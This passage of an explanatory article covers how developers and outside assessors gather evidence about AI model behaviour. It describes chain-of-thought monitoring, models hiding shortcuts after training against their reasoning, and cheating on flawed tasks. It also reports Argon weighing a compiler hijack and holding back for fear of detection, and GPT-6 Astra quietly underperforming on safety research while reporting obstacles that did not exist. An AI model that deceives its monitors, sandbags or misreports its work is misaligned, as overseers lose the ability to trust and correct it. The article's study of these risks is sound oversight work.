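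Researchers can run a similar experiment on the model's text. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models to reason before acting about a set of rules against covert action, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that, in tests covering more than 180 environments, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

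However, The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the training also made the models say more explicitly that they suspected a test, and that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the written reasoning. Part of the roughly thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from the models recognising tests better.

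Editing the reasoning is easier than altering activations, because an evaluator only needs to be able to change the text and let the model continue from it. But it doesn't remove any awareness of the test that is absent from the written reasoning.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning can show why a model passed a test. Thezvi quotes a passage in which Argon considers hijacking a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. Argon rejects the idea because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A record of its behaviour alone would show only that it didn't hijack the compiler. The reasoning suggests that Argon held back at least partly because it expected researchers to find out, and that reason might not apply if it thought nobody was looking.

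There is good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to reflect how it reaches its answer on hard tasks. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so in a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On easy tasks it may not need to, and the written reasoning may contribute nothing to the answer. Google's results for Argon are consistent with this. According to thezvi, the model could often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it had an incentive to, but doing so hurt its performance on hard tasks.

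A study by OpenAI and several universities asked 13 models to solve problems while changing how they reasoned, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, depending on the model, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. This is reassuring about those models, but the newest was GPT-5.2. A model that can't change its reasoning when instructed may also have learned during training to leave something out of it.

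Training can accidentally teach a model to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning. In a run that Dragan and Popa describe, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts would have missed the unmentioned ones.

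The model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and gradient descent reinforces whichever works. Someone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement, but the actual improvement was smaller. The reasoning also became less informative about individual answers. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its tasks and never mentions one it did not take. If 11.2% of its shortcuts go unmentioned, there is a 1.2% chance that the model took a shortcut when its reasoning mentions none. That chance rises to 3.9% if 36.4% go unmentioned.

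OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had reported the same effect from a deliberate test. Penalising a model for writing about cheating did not stop most of the cheating and led the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI recommended against applying strong pressure of this kind to the reasoning of leading models. Google avoids training directly against its monitors for the same reason.

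Developers can break this policy by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to the program that calculated its rewards. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. It weakens any claim that depends on the reasoning being honest, though it does not prove that the reasoning became misleading.

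Even training that does not target the reasoning may make it less informative. A team at UK AISI compared two training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in programming tasks although the instructions forbade it. One run included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from what it would originally have written. In that run, but not in the other, the reasoning stopped matching what the model did. This may be because the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such text. The comparison covers only two runs, and the team calls it preliminary.

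Training on a measurement changes what the measurement shows, and this applies to measurements of a model's internals too. If developers penalised a model whenever a detector flagged deception, the model could learn to represent deception in a way that the detector misses. Developers therefore have reason to keep some of their evidence out of training, even when training on it would make the model look better.

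A behavioural comparison can also reveal a problem that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary steps to safety research tasks, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the monitors did not flag it. The researchers then gave the model matched programming tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities work. thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and about 16% on the capabilities versions.

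The comparison shows that the task description affected the model's work, but not why. OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. A simpler explanation is that the model treated the tasks as dubious and did them badly instead of refusing openly. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it. The gap matters to anyone deciding whether to use Astra for safety research, whatever its cause, and knowing the cause would help predict which other tasks the model will do badly.

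### What outside assessors can see

Outside groups have tested models for years with little more than the ability to run them. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let some of them apply their own methods to early versions of its models before release. This blackbox access supports claims about what a model does in the conditions the testers think of trying.

Developers have gradually given evaluators more access. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company shared existing internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer provided its most capable internal models, with their unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR needed the developers' approval to disclose any of this information.

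In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest of its three access levels need its approval to publish.

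OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do.

| Assessor | What it can examine | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and staff, but not model architecture | Whether Anthropic's tests, records and safeguards support its claims about risk |
| METR at OpenAI | Mainly the company's largest reinforcement learning run, with access by agreement | Whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitoring works in that run |
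| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Whether models work covertly against OpenAI and whether it would notice |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Approved models, safety documents and researchers | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | What lies behind unwanted behaviour |

Apollo's plan shows how many kinds of evidence one judgement can need. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that it will assess, where subversion means working covertly against the developer's intentions:

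- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion. The evidence for this is the training data and the record of what training rewarded.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion. This is a blackbox claim, and it depends on whether the models recognise the tests.
- Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI's staff used them. This rests on a record of real use, which is only as good as the monitoring behind it.
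- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. This depends on whether the written reasoning is faithful.

Apollo can investigate all of these without knowing how the model's activations produce its behaviour. Only Goodfire, among the four assessors, focuses on internals. It could supply whitebox evidence, but ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. It will also publish findings, according to ITPro.

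Assessors can use training records to decide which tests to run, although these records are strictly neither whitebox nor blackbox evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find, and it learned to cheat on them. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things if they told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. An assessor who knew about the flawed tasks would have had a reason to try this, which someone with only the finished model might never have done.

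Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts knowledge of how models were trained as part of the access evaluators need. Anthropic also lists independence from the company, freedom to publish, and the expertise to notice when a test fails, for instance because a model is pretending to be aligned.

Critics doubt that OpenAI's arrangements meet such a standard. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks talking to employees is important because they can point out what an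 assessor has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond those it has already approved.

Time also limits what evaluators can examine. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The amount they could examine limited their judgement, as did what OpenAI let them see.

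### What users have to take on others' word

Most users can only run the released model and read what others publish about it. They can record how it behaves on their own tasks, and independent tests add to that record. For example, Gray Swan's measurements of cheating, reported by TechRadar, were in double figures for several widely used models, far higher than for the best ones. Someone choosing a model for unsupervised programming can use these results without knowing anything about the models' internals.

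Users cannot check whether the developer reported all the relevant tests, whether the model recognised that it was being tested, or whether training had already affected the evidence. They may also see only a summary of the model's reasoning, written by a separate model. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that developers could give users such summaries and leave the original reasoning unrestricted for monitoring.

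An outside assessment can fill some of these gaps if the assessor is independent and free to report. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their outside reviewers.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden flaw, and that an assessor would find and publish 70% of such flaws without false alarms. A report that mentions no such flaw lowers the chance to 3.2%. If the assessor could examine only the areas where half of such flaws occur, and would find and publish 70% of the flaws there, the chance falls only to 6.7%. A favourable report is therefore hard to interpret unless it describes what the assessor could not examine.

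Apollo's agreement with OpenAI provides for some of this. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.
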